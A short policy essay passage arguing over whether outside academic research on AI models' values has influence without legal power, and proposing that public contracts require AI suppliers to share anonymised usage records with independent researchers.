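Sceptics can argue that outside researchers lack power over AI companies, and that grants cannot give it to them. A developer settles a model's values when it writes the rules and trains the model, and it may release a replacement before an outside study of the first one appears. Academics usually test older models and cannot inspect how the company trained them, and nobody has to act on their findings. When ARIA dropped the non-profit that might have used its teams' work, the teams could not make an AI company use it instead. On this view, more grants would mostly produce more papers, so a government that cares about AI's values should pass a law or change its contracts.

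But laws and contracts need content, which research can supply. The American order on "woke AI" uses the government's buying power, yet agencies need research to tell whether a model is neutral. Studies of genetic testing supplied much of the content of later medical guidelines, even though the researchers had no power over doctors. Companies can also change their rules in response to outside evidence, as OpenAI did after consulting 1,000 people.

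The sceptics' argument is weakest on the question of who should decide. A political theorist can study that without access to a model, and her work won't be out of date when the next model appears. The argument is much stronger on AI's effects, because a team that can't see how claimants use an AI adviser will struggle to measure how it affects them, however large the team's grant. A benefits office could solve this for its own adviser without a new law, by requiring the supplier to share anonymised records with independent researchers as a condition of the contract.
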